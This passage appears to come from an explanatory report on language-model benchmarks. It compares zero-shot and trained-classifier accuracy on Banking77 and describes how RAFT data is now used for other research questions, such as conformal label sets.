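Banking77 is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol got 86.0% without any examples, far above GPT-3's results in 2021. Ying and Thomas's classifier, which used decision trees and a ready-made numerical representation of each sentence, got 88.2% after training on about 8,000 labelled queries. The two figures come from different items, but they suggest that a leading model with no labelled examples now does about as well as a simple method trained on thousands. How much either could improve depends on how many of the labels are wrong, and nobody has published a manual count.

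RAFT has no comparable record for 2026 models. Researchers still use its data, but for other questions. *CAOS* (2026), for example, uses Llama-2-7B to produce sets of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and measures how small the sets are. To compare a current model with the crowdworkers' 0.735, researchers could score it on the nine datasets whose test labels are public, but the model may have been trained on those labels.
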